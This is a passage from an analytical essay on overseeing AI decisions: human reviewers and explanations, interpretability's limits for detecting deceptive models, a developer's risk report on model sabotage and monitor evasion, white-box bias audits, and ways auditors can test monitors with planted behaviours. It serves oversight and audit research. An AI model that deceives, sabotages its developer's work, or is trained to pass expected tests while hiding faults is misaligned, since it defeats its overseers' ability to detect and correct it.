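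One reply is that people still need someone with the power to correct an obvious mistake. Green's proposal allows for this, since he objects only to relying on human review without evidence. His argument also applies less strongly to a chatbot user who can ignore an answer than to someone whose benefits depend on an official's decision.

The experiments on explanations support Green's demand for evidence. People checking AI-extracted facts missed far more false ones when they had only the model's explanation than when they had the original article. A law that requires human review without specifying what the reviewer will see could lead to either result. Before relying on reviewers, an organisation could add known errors to the material they check and measure how many they catch.

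### Who feels responsible for the decision

Explanations may also make reviewers feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced its recommendation. The study measured how often people abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice, and how often they corrected a mistake by following good advice.

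The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of people abandoning a correct judgment. But it also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and the responsibility they attributed to it, both of which were associated with more such cases. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people used good advice to correct their own mistakes.

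The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations, so the links from trust and responsibility to mistakes are correlations. Something else may have led people both to trust the AI and to follow its bad advice. The task also had low stakes, and a doctor who could lose her licence might not hand over responsibility so readily.

If the effect occurs at work, explanations could leave a reviewer legally accountable for decisions that she feels belong to the AI. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a related problem a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer enough time and evidence to disagree with the AI, and by holding whoever chose the system responsible for faults the reviewer couldn't have seen.

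### How much weight internal tools can bear

The strongest claims for internal tools concern faults that neither users nor trace monitors can see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the tools he hopes for to a medical scan. A developer would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, treat them, then scan again. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He also noted that opacity prevents some uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions for which the law requires an explanation.

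Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools leave too much of a model's computation unexplained to rule out deception. If a tool finds no deception, the model may still be deceptive. He expects other methods to be unreliable too, so he favours using interpretability tools as one layer among several.

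A simple calculation shows how much depends on a tool's miss rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a tool that never raises false alarms would find it half the time. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

To bring the chance below 1%, the tool would need to find about 91% of such objectives. Nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise in ordinary training, because researchers have measured detection mainly on faults they planted themselves. In those tests, skilful questioning usually worked at least as well as reading activations.

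The evidence so far therefore favours Nanda's view of what interpretability tools can do now, but it doesn't refute Amodei's view of what they could become. Even Anthropic's own safety case doesn't rest mainly on these tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists three main protections against the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work: internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine those audits and gives seven lines of evidence, one of which is "exploratory interpretability investigations". The report's monitoring measures also include ways for outside users to report problems.

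### Access for outside auditors

If only developers can use internal tools, the public has to trust the results they report. The *Risk Report* rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic wrote the report, built the model and redacted one of the appendices. A developer may have good reasons to withhold details, such as preventing a model from learning how to avoid a monitor, but an outside reader can't tell whether a redaction protects the monitor or hides a weakness in it.

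*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need to do more than query a model, because they may miss faults that their prompts don't trigger. White-box access to the model's internals lets them search for failures more efficiently and examine how the model produces its answers. The paper also calls for giving auditors information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data. To limit the risk of leaks, it suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards that might let an auditor study a model without taking a copy of its weights.

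*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers simulated using language models in court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. An ordinary black-box test for gender bias changes words such as "he" and "she" and compares the model's decisions, but a model can also infer gender from other details, such as a person's occupation.

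The researchers therefore removed explicit signs of gender from the text or made them neutral, then changed the model's internal representation of gender. If h is an activation and v is the pattern for gender, they replaced h with

h′ = (h − sv̂) + λv,

where v̂ is the same pattern scaled to a length of one and s is how much of it the activation already contains. The part in brackets removes the existing gender signal, and λ adds a chosen amount back, in either direction. If a credit decision changes as λ moves from −1 to 1, it depends on that pattern.

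This method consistently found a substantial dependence on protected attributes, such as gender, even where the black-box test suggested little or no bias. A check with a different set of changes to the text also revealed bias that the original black-box test had missed. This makes the finding more credible, but also means a better black-box test could have found the problem. The amount of bias is uncertain because changing activations directly can put a model in a state that no real application would produce.

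White-box tests may also detect problems that other tests miss. Cyberey and colleagues warn that companies can train models to pass the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. If a company has trained a model to ignore names, an auditor who only swaps names will find nothing, but one who changes the model's internal representation of gender might still detect gender's influence.

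The EU's AI Office can now order companies to explain their AI systems and provide access to them, under Article 75a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that give it false or incomplete information. The article doesn't specify whether access includes activations or full reasoning traces.

The AI Office's power mainly covers systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A recruitment tool that another firm builds on Claude would usually fall to a national authority. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states had not yet appointed one.

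Auditors can also check a developer's claims without running every internal tool. They could plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's team finds it, or randomly sample sessions that the monitor passed and look for misconduct. Both tests measure what the developer misses, and auditors can publish the results without revealing how the monitor works. The developer would have to agree not to choose the sample or veto publication.
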